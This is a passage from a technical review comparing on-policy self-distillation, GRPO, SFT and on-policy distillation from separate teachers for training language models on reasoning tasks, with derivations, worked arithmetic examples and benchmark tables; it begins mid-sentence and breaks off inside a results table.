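If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of groups. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, more than half of the batches had no variation in reward within the first 100 steps. Researchers often discard groups with identical rewards and sample others until the batch is full, but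 this requires extra rollouts and removes the problems the model cannot yet solve.

When a group contains both successes and failures, the signal is noisy because it applies equally to good and bad steps, but on average it points towards a higher success rate.

### A reward for every token

Reinforcement learning methods of this kind adjust the weights in the direction

$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

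which is called a *policy gradient*. A positive $A_t$ makes the sampled token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In GRPO, $A_t$ is the same number throughout the rollout. Zhao and colleagues show that the sampled-token version of OPSD has exactly the same form, with the log-ratio as a separate reward for each token:

$$A_t=\ln\frac{q_t(\hat y_t)}{\pi_t(\hat y_t)}$$

These rewards need no group of rollouts, and they are available even if every attempt fails.

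Averaged over the tokens the student might sample, this update is a step down the gradient of the reverse KL:

$$\sum_v \pi_t(v)\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{\pi_t(v)}\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(v)=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

The derivative of the KL has one more term, $\sum_v\pi_t(v)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_t(v)$, which is zero because it is the gradient of a sum of probabilities that always equals 1. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments use forward KL, to which this equivalence doesn't apply.

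Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *β-OPSD*, place self-distillation within a standard family of reinforcement learning objectives. These objectives maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the initial model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\hat y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The reward is $\ln(q(\hat y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat y))$, the log-ratio of the teacher's probability for the whole rollout to the reference policy's. At $\beta=1$ the reference terms cancel, and the objective becomes the negative reverse KL from student to teacher. A larger $\beta$ keeps the target closer to the reference policy, with the target proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\,q^{\,1/\beta}$. For example, if the reference gives 42 a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the target at $\beta=2$ gives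 it about 0.91.

Self-distillation can therefore be a form of reinforcement learning in the mathematical sense, but its reward comes from the teacher's probabilities rather than from checking the answer.

### What the token rewards add up to

If student and teacher have the same weights, each token's reward is its pointwise mutual information with the known solution. This requires a coherent model, whose predictions with and without the solution both follow from one joint distribution $P$ over rollouts and solutions. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite the reward in terms of the solution's probability:

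$$\frac{q_t(\hat y_t)}{\pi_t(\hat y_t)}=\frac{P(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t},y^*)}{P(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}=\frac{P(y^*\mid x,\hat y_{\le t})}{P(y^*\mid x,\hat y_{<t})}$$

A token's reward is the logarithm of the factor by which that token raises or lowers the probability of the known solution. When the rewards are added up, the numerator at each step cancels the denominator at the next:

$$\sum_t\ln\frac{q_t(\hat y_t)}{\pi_t(\hat y_t)}=\ln\frac{P(y^*\mid x,\hat y)}{P(y^*\mid x)}$$

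Suppose the model initially gives the known solution to 17 × 6 a probability of 0.02. After the line "10 × 6 = 60", which also appears in the solution, the probability rises to 0.04, for a reward of ln 2, or +0.69. The line "7 × 6 = 48" then lowers it to 0.004, for a reward of ln 0.1, or −2.30. The total is −1.61, which is ln(0.004/0.02).

This total measures how strongly the rollout points to one particular solution. A correct rollout that uses another method can therefore score below zero, while one that follows the solution's wording but makes an error in the last line can score above zero.

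Some tokens also receive rewards without helping to solve the problem. In one of Shen, Huang and colleagues' programming examples, `import` and a stock opening phrase received about as much reward as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, CREDIT, puts the same response and feedback after an unrelated problem, measures the teacher's log-probability for each token there, and subtracts part of it from the token's reward. This removes much of the reward for tokens that suit any problem.

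The student's rollouts also tend to score below zero, however good they are, because the expected reward for a token the student samples in any state is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,q_t)$, which is never positive.

The rewards would measure success if the teacher's extra information were the fact that the rollout will succeed. Li, Hong and Lan (2026), in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, derive the ideal target for this case. Let $V(s)$ be the probability that the current policy succeeds from state $s$, and $V(s,v)$ the probability that it succeeds after choosing token $v$ there. Among the policy's successful rollouts that pass through $s$, the next token has the distribution

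$$\pi^+(v\mid s)=\pi(v\mid s)\,\frac{V(s,v)}{V(s)}$$

A known final answer gives the teacher little information for supervising each step. AIME answers are integers below 1,000, so knowing one supplies at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, of information on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the model's predictions with and without the answer are probabilistically consistent, that limit applies to the whole rollout, so the average over 500 tokens is at most about 0.014 nats per token. Li, Hong and Lan found that showing an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only the final answer to AIME problems changed the log-probability of its sampled tokens by 0.039 on average, mostly near the end. On two benchmarks with full worked solutions, the changes were 0.53 and 0.90. A larger change isn't necessarily more useful, but a teacher whose predictions barely change can't correct much.

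### Testing whether the scores track success

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether token scores distinguish right rollouts from wrong ones, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. Another model read each rollout and the reference solution, then wrote one helpful comment and one that was plausible but wrong. A token's score was its log-probability given the helpful comment minus its log-probability given the wrong one.

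Averaged over each rollout, after the adjustments used in training, these scores were no better than chance, with a randomly chosen correct rollout outscoring a randomly chosen wrong one 50.5% of the time. A separate judge model with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained enough information to do better. Nguyen and colleagues also compared the probabilities given the helpful comment with those given no comment, and the mean score per token was −0.033 for correct rollouts and −0.050 for wrong ones. This fits the prediction that the student's own tokens score below zero on average, with only a small difference due to correctness.

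Training on an outcome reward alone reached 64.2% on AIME 2025. Each of five ways of adding the token scores to that reward did worse, reaching between 24.2% and 33.9%.

The result was very different when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on biology questions with SDPO, using a teacher that saw the correct answer. Correct rollouts outscored wrong ones 92% of the time with thinking mode off and 81% with it on. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3% with thinking mode off and from 26.3% to 54.3% with it on.

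Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking whether scores separate correct rollouts from incorrect ones before training on them. The check takes little compute, but two cases are not enough to show how well it predicts the results of training, especially since they also differ in model, task, feedback and loss. The AIME teacher saw comments with some numbers masked, rather than the worked solution that OPSD provides, so the failure on AIME may not carry over to OPSD.

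### Credit for where a step leads

A per-step loss gives a token no credit or blame for the states it leads to. Suppose the student chooses a method to which it and the teacher assign the same probability, so the choice scores 0. If the method then leads to five steps that each score −0.5, the ordinary update penalises those five steps but not the choice of method.

Xu and colleagues correct this by giving each token a *return-to-go*, the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

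$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\ln\frac{q_k(\hat y_k)}{\pi_k(\hat y_k)}$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the ordinary per-step update, while setting it to 1 gives the exact gradient of the reverse KL between whole rollouts. With $\gamma=1$, the choice of method in the example scores −2.5. Xu and colleagues use a value below 1 because the sums become large and noisy over long rollouts. With $\gamma=0.9$, the choice scores −1.84. Discounting, combined with the more cautious targets described above, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition maths by up to 9.2 percentage points over ordinary OPSD.

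Return-to-go lets the update take later states into account, but it still sums disagreement with the teacher. If a solution method leads to steps to which the teacher assigns low probability, it loses credit even when it produces the right answer.

An outcome reward can favour a method that differs from the known solution's. Suppose the student starts 17 × 6 with "20" (for 20 × 6 − 3 × 6) in 10% of attempts and gets 90% of those right. In the rest, it uses the known solution's method and gets 60% right. Its overall success rate is 63%, so the ideal target probability for "20" is 0.1 × 0.9/0.63, or about 0.14. Reinforcement learning therefore makes this opening more common. A teacher that has read the known solution and gives "20" a probability of 0.02 makes it rarer, even though the student succeeds more often with it.

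Reinforcement learning can only favour what the model already tries. About 57% of groups of eight rollouts will contain at least one that begins with "20". If the student used that opening only once in a thousand attempts, 0.8% of groups would contain it. A teacher given the solution can immediately raise the probability of a method that appears there.

By the same reasoning, a model can learn from rewards to backtrack without ever seeing an example. Suppose that after writing "7 × 6 = 48", the model writes "wait" 5% of the time and succeeds in half of those attempts, but succeeds only 2% of the time when it carries on. Its overall chance of success from this state is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.4%. The ideal target probability for "wait" is therefore 0.025/0.044, or about 57%. A known solution with no mistakes contains no backtracking, so SFT on such solutions never increases the use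 of "wait". A teacher shown the solution may or may not favour "wait", depending on how the teacher continues from errors.

*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* gives a condition under which the two methods would agree. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) calls a teacher "reward-consistent" if its per-step update points in the same direction as the policy gradient of the expected reward. It is enough that, for some positive constant $b$ and a number $c(s)$ that depends only on the state,

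$$\ln\frac{q(v\mid s)}{\pi(v\mid s)}=\frac{V(s,v)-V(s)}{b}+c(s)$$

When the teacher's preferences already reflect each token's effect on later success, looking only one step ahead loses nothing. Ranking the tokens correctly is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2 and scores 0, 1 and 4. The order is right, but the scores put too much weight on the third token. Showing a model the solution does nothing to ensure that its preferences are in proportion to the tokens' effects.

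### Which gets better results?

Parsing researchers compared per-step supervision with a reward at the end before language models made self-distillation practical. In *Policy Gradient as a Proxy for Dynamic Oracles in Constituency Parsing* (2018), Fried and Klein trained parsers with a single reward for the quality of the finished tree. This usually beat training on a static oracle's fixed sequence of actions. Some parsers also had a dynamic oracle, designed to give the best action in any state. For these parsers, the reward typically recovered a substantial part of the oracle's benefit, but not all of it. A language model shown a solution cannot guarantee the best action in every state, as those oracles were designed to do. The reward's main advantage was that it did not require designing an oracle for each parser.

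For OPSD, Zhao and colleagues report the following average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. All three training methods used the same dataset.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | SFT | GRPO, peak | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

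The peak columns overstate the accuracy a user would get, because they use the test scores to pick the best checkpoint separately for each competition. For the 4-billion-parameter model, OPSD peaked at step 25 on AIME 2024, step 50 on AIME 2025 and step 75 on HMMT. The best single checkpoint averaged 62.8%, below the 63.6% average of the three peaks. GRPO's peaks have a similar problem, since they are the best results within 500 steps. At step 100, OPSD was behind GRPO's peak for both larger models. Chance variation in the sampled answers adds a standard error of up to about 1.5 points to each average, so only the 1.7-billion-parameter model shows a clear advantage for OPSD.

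SFT reduced accuracy at every size. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the concise reference solutions, which taught the models to reason more briefly. SFT on longer solutions might have done better.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched comparison, training with each method for 50 steps on the same problems in the same order. The maths scores are from competition problems, and the coding scores are from three programming benchmarks.

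| Task and model | Before training | OPSD | GRPO | OPSD, GPU-hours | GRPO, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 1.7 billion | 34.0% | 38.0% | 37.1% | 0.7 | 114 |
| Maths, 4 billion | 62.3% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 1.1 | 172 |
| Maths, 8 billion | 64.1% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 2.2 | 280 |
| Coding, 1.7 billion | 58.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 1.1 | 102 |
| Coding, 4 billion | 70.6% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 1.2 | 70 |
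| Coding, 8 billion | 71.3% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 1.8 | 62 |

OPSD again helped the smallest model on maths but made both larger ones worse. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Li, Xue and colleagues used the same reasoning mode for student and teacher, which may explain some of the difference in results. GRPO was safer, though it barely improved the larger models in 50 steps. On the maths problems, it used over 100 times as much computing time as OPSD.

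Li, Hong and Lan got a more favourable result for OPSD when they trained base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions, for 1,500 steps. At both 8 and 32 billion parameters, models trained with OPSD outscored those trained with GRPO on all five maths and coding benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the smaller model scored 24.4% with OPSD and 21.6% with GRPO, while the larger scored 37.1% with OPSD and 34.5% with GRPO. But Li, Xue and colleagues found that OPSD lowered a 4-billion-parameter base model's maths score from 7.3% to 4.8%. The two teams used different data and gave the teacher different information, and Li, Hong and Lan also penalised movement away from the initial model. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

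The evidence is stronger when the teacher sees feedback. On LiveCodeBench v6, Hübotter and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. Shen, Huang and colleagues also found that SDPO substantially outperformed GRPO on scientific questions, with both a Qwen3 model and an OLMo model from a different developer. A higher score alone does not show that the information given to the teacher caused the improvement.

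### Tokens and time

Robert and Qader cite 20.6 seconds per update for OPSD and 11.2 for GRPO. These figures come from Li, Hong and Lan, who sampled eight rollouts per problem with both methods.

Zhao and colleagues' version of OPSD samples one rollout of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while their GRPO runs sampled eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, so GRPO's token limit per problem was 125 times as high. Li, Xue and colleagues' GPU-hours show that OPSD saves computation when it generates fewer tokens. Robert and Qader conclude that generating fewer tokens does not save computation, but they base this on timings from a set-up in which OPSD did not generate fewer tokens.

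This saving depends on supervising only the beginning of each attempt, which GRPO cannot do because it needs a final answer to score.

### Combining the two signals

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to add their losses. Li, Hong and Lan gave GRPO and OPSD equal weight, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 25.7% on AIME 2025, slightly above either method alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested five combinations that also added token scores to an outcome reward, and all five did far worse than the reward alone. Token scores that are unrelated to success can therefore harm a model even when it is also trained with an outcome reward.

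In another approach, RLSD, the outcome determines whether tokens become more or less likely, and the teacher's scores determine by how much. RLSD scored 25.3% in the same AIME comparison. The teacher can no longer turn a correct rollout's reward into a penalty, but if it gives nearly all the weight to stylistic tokens, the steps that mattered receive almost none.

In Li, Hong and Lan's own method, *Hindsight Self-Distillation*, when an attempt fails and another in its group succeeds, the teacher sees the successful attempt along with the answer. About 55% of the resulting signal fell within eight tokens of the point where the two attempts first differed, compared with less than a fifth for a teacher shown only the answer. The model scored 28.1% on AIME 2025, the best result in the comparison. However, the first difference may be a harmless change of wording, and when the whole group fails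 there is no successful attempt to show. With eight attempts per problem, the share of attempts that fail but have a successful counterpart peaks at 65%, when the success rate is about 25%.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* addresses problems on which every attempt fails. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split an expert's solution into steps and give the model the problem and the first few steps. The model reasons freely, then writes the next step. Its reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's:

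$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

$M$ is the number of matching elements that a standard text-comparison algorithm finds, and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at the same step. The rewards usually differ even when every attempt is wrong, so the model can still learn from them.

Similarity is only a rough measure of correctness. Suppose the expert's step is "7 × 6 = 42" and each number or symbol counts as one element. The wrong step "7 × 6 = 48" matches four of the five elements and scores 0.8. The correct step "6 × 7 = 42" scores only 0.6, because only three of its elements match in order.

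In this method, the model writes only the current step. The earlier steps all come from the expert, so the model never practises continuing from a wrong step of its own. In this respect, the method is closer to SFT than to OPSD or ordinary GRPO, although it doesn't force the model to copy the expert's reasoning word for word.

Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 difficult maths problems. SFT made the model worse, and reinforcement learning with an outcome reward helped only slightly. Supervised Reinforcement Learning helped considerably more, and following it with outcome-based training worked best. That order makes sense if the first stage raises the success rate on hard problems above zero, because GRPO can then learn from differences in reward between attempts. It can also reward correct answers that do not resemble the expert's.

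## How does it differ from on-policy distillation from a separate teacher?

On-policy distillation and solution-supervised rollout training both compare the student with a target at every position of the student's own rollout. In on-policy distillation, a separate teacher receives the same text as the student and predicts better because it is larger or has had more training, whereas a solution-conditioned teacher has the student's weights, or an earlier version of them, and predicts better only because its prompt contains the answer.

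A student with enough capacity could match a separate teacher completely, but some loss always remains when the teacher is conditioned on the solution.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because many students are much smaller than their teachers. A large teacher might put nearly all its probability on 17,802 straight after "387 × 46 =", while a small student can reach that number only through intermediate steps. The student can see everything needed to work out the product but can't compute it in one step, so training on this target mostly teaches it to guess.

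### Generalized Knowledge Distillation

Agarwal and colleagues introduced *Generalized Knowledge Distillation* (GKD), which treats the source of the text and the divergence as separate settings. At each update, the training program uses the student's own rollouts with probability $\lambda$ and a fixed dataset otherwise. The loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{data}}\big[\bar D(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\bar D(x,\hat y)\big]$$

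where $\bar D$ is the divergence between teacher and student, averaged over the positions of the text. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary distillation on fixed text, and $\lambda=1$ gives on-policy distillation.

The teacher was a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 and 800 million. Agarwal and colleagues first fine-tuned the students on each task, because the method assumes that a student already writes well enough for the teacher's feedback to be useful. Averaged over student sizes, on-policy GKD's improvement over the starting student was 2.1 times that of the usual distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in school maths. In summarisation, it did better with 5% of the articles and no reference summaries than distillation on fixed text did with the whole dataset. Piskorz and colleagues later found almost no difference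 on average between training on the student's own text and training on fixed text, so the benefit evidently varies a great deal with the models and tasks.

The best divergence also varied with the task. Forward KL did well on school maths, but reverse KL did much better when the student had to learn to follow many kinds of instruction.

### Distillation run as reinforcement learning

In an October 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, Kevin Lu described a simpler version that needs only a small change to existing reinforcement learning code. The student samples a rollout, and the teacher computes its log-probability for each sampled token in one forward pass. Each token's reward is the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, as in the sampled-token version of OPSD.

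With either kind of teacher, this reward does little to raise the probability of tokens the student rarely samples. Suppose the student is almost sure that 7 × 6 is 48 and gives 42 a probability of 0.001, while the teacher gives 42 a probability of 0.99. Under forward KL, the update pushes the logit of 42 up with a strength of 0.99. Under reverse KL, the push is only about 0.01 on average, because the student samples 42 once in a thousand attempts. Lu therefore recommends SFT first, to make the relevant tokens likely enough for distillation to work.

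In Lu's main experiment, SFT on 400,000 examples brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating the SFT trend to five times as much data, Lu estimates that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach 70%. By that estimate, distillation used a ninth of the compute, or a thirtieth if the compute for the teacher to write the SFT examples is included. The Qwen team compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning by running both from a model at 55.0%. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

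These savings don't account for producing the teacher. Lu also trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the original base model, which caught up in fewer than 10. Reinforcement learning had used most of its computation to search for a better strategy, which distillation only had to copy. A developer without a better model to use as the teacher still has to do that search. OPSD avoids this step but needs worked solutions, whereas a separate teacher can score attempts at problems that have none.

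A separate teacher does not have to be larger or newer than the student. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, through a series of reinforcement learning stages, some of which damaged abilities from earlier stages. To restore those abilities, they chose the strongest checkpoint from their own training for each domain and distilled them all into the current model.

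GRPO on maths problems alone raised the model's AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 91.0 after 25 steps. Distillation from the same starting point reached 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher. The one-point difference amounts to less than one problem. The maths teacher was also the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning, so the student was recovering an ability it had recently had.

The difference was clearer on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. Distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while reinforcement learning from human feedback reached 81.7 after 100 steps and was at 80.7 after 160. On creative writing, both methods ended at about 71. But the teacher for this domain was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the 52 steps don't include that training.

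### Access and cost

Comparing next-token probabilities requires the student and teacher to divide text into the same tokens. If one model treats "102" as a single token and the other as three digits, the first gives a probability for "102" and the second gives one for "1", so the two can't be compared directly. A copy of the student has the same vocabulary, as do Nemotron's earlier checkpoints, but another developer's model usually doesn't. The teacher's owner must also expose the model's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models.

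When the teacher is large, its forward pass takes a substantial share of the computation, about half in Lu's calculation, which assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. A teacher the same size as the student would need roughly a quarter as much computation for this pass, plus some to read the solution.

Shorter rollouts save more. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) froze 64 rollouts on one maths problem and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on prefixes of each, from 128 to 7,168 tokens long. Prefixes longer than 1,024 tokens added little accuracy. They then trained on one block of 1,024 tokens at a time. Training on the fourth block closed 92% of the gap between student and teacher in that block, and 54–67% of the gap in the three earlier blocks, which were not used in that training.

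The student can therefore learn from corrections on late tokens, but early tokens provide most of the same corrections. This overlap could be another reason why longer rollouts did not consistently help OPSD. Zhao and colleagues attributed that result to the teacher having little left to correct. Yao and colleagues reduced the repetition by picking a random rollout length for each batch, usually a short one. On maths, this gave slightly higher accuracy than full rollouts while using about 45% of the compute per update.

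### When the teacher is wrong

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested whether a separate teacher helps only on problems it can solve. They used two students, each with two teachers. One teacher was a larger model trained with the same recipe as the student, and the other was a smaller model that had additional reinforcement learning on maths. They trained each student on 7,000 problems that both its teachers had solved, or on 7,000 that both had failed, judged by one attempt per teacher. The table shows the change in average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, in percentage points.

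| Student | Teacher | Problems the teachers solved | Problems the teachers failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion, extra reinforcement learning | +4.4 | +6.1 |
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 7 billion, same recipe | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 4 billion, extra reinforcement learning | +13.4 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 8 billion, same recipe | +0.2 | +1.2 |

The choice of teacher mattered far more than whether it could solve the training problems. The teachers could probably have solved some of the "failed" problems, since one attempt is a rough test, but that can't explain why solving the problems brought no advantage at all. The students must have learned a general way of reasoning. Lu's results support this, since training on rollouts for just one maths problem brought a student close to its teacher's AIME score.

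Yang, Tang and colleagues argue that this way of reasoning includes being uncertain at the right positions. A teacher trained with reinforcement learning spreads its probability over several tokens at some positions and concentrates it on one token at others. The researchers found that imposing a successful teacher's pattern of certainty on another teacher, without changing how that teacher ranked the tokens, was alone enough to improve the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly concludes that the teacher must have capabilities that are new to the student and a way of thinking compatible with the student's, and that a higher score is not enough.

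Unlike a separate teacher, a solution-conditioned teacher reasons in the same general way as the student, and its advantage is specific to each problem. A mistake in the reference solution is therefore more serious. If $y^*$ contained the line "7 × 6 = 48", the teacher would favour 48 and penalise the student for writing 42.

### Judging text that the teacher would not have written

Training on the student's own rollouts matches its training text to what it produces in use, but the teacher then has to make predictions from text unlike its own. Song and Zheng point out that a teacher can be accurate when it works alone and still be weak in the states where distillation uses it. For example, the teacher's rate of correct continuations fell from 82% to 29% as it took over from longer portions of wrong rollouts.

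*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested how often a separate teacher's signal on the final answer has the right sign, meaning positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the test used one correct and one incorrect rollout for each of 500 maths problems. The sign was wrong in 30.6% of cases with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, 34.7% with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6% with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. The largest teacher gave a negative signal to 97.8% of correct answers and 96.6% of wrong ones, so its signal on the answer reflected little more than how much the student's text differed from its own.

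The final answer is the least favourable place to test a teacher, though, because it usually follows from the text before it, as in the ice-cube example. The useful corrections probably come earlier, where the student chooses its approach.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, developed a measure for those earlier positions. They sampled many continuations after each likely next token to estimate how often the student went on to succeed. With $V$ again for the chance of success, the change in logits that most increases it, and the change that reverse KL makes, are

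$$\pi(v)\big(V(s,v)-V(s)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(v)\Big(\ln\frac{q(v)}{\pi(v)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

The score for a position is the cosine similarity of these two sets of changes. It is +1 if distillation pushes in the ideal direction and −1 if it pushes in the opposite direction.

On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, the average score was about 0.03 for students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but scores at individual positions covered almost the whole range. If every score were +1 or −1, an average of 0.03 would mean that the teacher pushed the right way 51 or 52% of the time. No single push is reliable, but training can still work because it adds up a very large number of them.

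Scores were higher on rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. For the larger student on BoolQ, the average was 0.058 on incorrect rollouts and 0.001 on correct ones. When the researchers gave more weight to positions where the choice of token strongly affected success, the averages across both students and two tests were 0.09 to 0.12 on incorrect rollouts and 0.01 to 0.05 on correct ones. These results suggest concentrating distillation on incorrect rollouts, where an update in the right direction also helps more. But the researchers took these measurements without training a model, so they don't show how much this would improve accuracy.

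The same experiment compared larger teachers with copies of the student given a correct solution in their prompt. MMLU, the second test, measures knowledge of many subjects.

| Teacher | 0.6B student, BoolQ | 0.6B student, MMLU | 1.7B student, BoolQ | 1.7B student, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy shown a solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Copy shown a summary of a solution | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
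| Separate model, 4 billion | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Separate model, 8 billion | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| Separate model, 14 billion | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

For the smaller student, a copy of itself that had been shown a solution gave better guidance than a model 23 times its size. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a small student can make more use of a hint in its own style than of a much larger model's reasoning. For the larger student, neither kind of teacher was consistently better. The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.02 to 0.04 on either side of each figure, so most of the differences within a column could be due to chance.

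One remedy is to train the teacher to continue from the student's text. Song and Zheng describe two methods for this, SCOUT and Prep-OPD. SCOUT repeats the training as the student changes, while Prep-OPD does it once, before distillation begins.

### Can the student surpass its teacher?

A student that perfectly matched a separate teacher would be as good as that teacher. When the teacher is the same model given the solution, the student's limit is how well the model performs with the solution, minus any advantage that depends on information the student can't infer from the problem alone.

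Some methods train the student to go beyond a separate teacher. Agarwal and colleagues added a reward for factual consistency to the distillation loss, and the student's summaries became more consistent with their source articles than the teacher's. Song and Zheng describe G-OPD, which exaggerates the difference between the teacher and a reference model. Its ideal target has the same form as the one in *β-OPSD*, but with $\beta$ below 1, which takes the target beyond the teacher. If the reference gives 42 a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, then $\beta=0.5$ gives it about 0.94. This can help in maths and coding, but exaggerating the difference too much lowers accuracy and makes responses longer.

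Nie reports a student that surpassed its teacher without any such addition. The teacher was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that Nie had deliberately damaged with overly aggressive SFT on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nie used TruthfulQA and MMLU to measure how well the models retained their earlier abilities.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.448 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
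| Damaged teacher | 0.420 | 0.245 | 0.364 |
| Student of the damaged teacher | 0.466 | 0.275 | 0.430 |

Nie's explanation is that some of the teacher's failures came from the states its own earlier tokens had led to. The student used only the teacher's next few tokens from states the student had reached itself, so it could benefit from good local predictions without following the teacher into bad states. On TruthfulQA and MMLU, the student may simply have moved only part of the way from the base model towards the teacher, since its scores lie between theirs. That can't explain GSM8K, where the student beat both.

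The study is very small, with one model, one training dataset, a small set of added weights and a single consumer graphics card. The GSM8K scores move in steps of 0.002, which suggests that the test set had 500 problems. If so, the student's lead over its teacher is about one and a half standard errors, and its lead over the base model could easily be due to chance.

### Targets longer than one token

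In Nie's successful runs, the teacher wrote a short continuation from the student's state and the student trained on it with cross-entropy. When Nie instead trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, accuracy on GSM8K collapsed to 0.040. Matching one token at a time worked for Agarwal and colleagues, Lu and the Nemotron developers, so something specific to Nie's set-up probably caused the collapse. There is still good reason to think longer targets might help.

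Suppose the student writes "7 × 6 = 48" and continues with "60 + 48 = 108". A good teacher might put most of its probability on "wait" right after the 48. The student learns to write "wait", but its rollout went on with "60", so the teacher's next target is for the state after "60", and the student isn't shown what should come after "wait".

*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the student on steps written by the teacher. The student first completes its rollout, which the training program divides into steps, such as paragraphs in a derivation or turns in an agent's task. The teacher then writes its own version of each step, for example "Wait, 7 × 6 is 42," continuing from the rollout up to that point. These versions don't replace the student's steps in the rollout, so every training target starts from a state that the student reached.

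The length of a step places this method between SFT and on-policy distillation. If the whole response is one step, the teacher writes a complete solution from the problem, and the method is SFT on the teacher's solutions. If each step is one token $\tilde y$ sampled from the teacher's probabilities $q$, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim q}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(\tilde y)\big]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

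The entropy $H(q)$ does not depend on the student, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising forward KL in the states the student visits. The teacher supplies only text, so the method doesn't need the teacher's probabilities or a shared vocabulary. For each rollout, the teacher generates about as many tokens as there are in one complete response.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on competition maths and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. For maths, the student and teacher each had 4 billion parameters. For ALFWorld, the student had 3 billion and the teacher had 7 billion. The table gives average accuracy on four maths competitions and the share of household tasks completed.

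| Model | Maths | Household, familiar | Household, unfamiliar | Household, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 46.0% | 85.7% | 76.9% | 6.6% |
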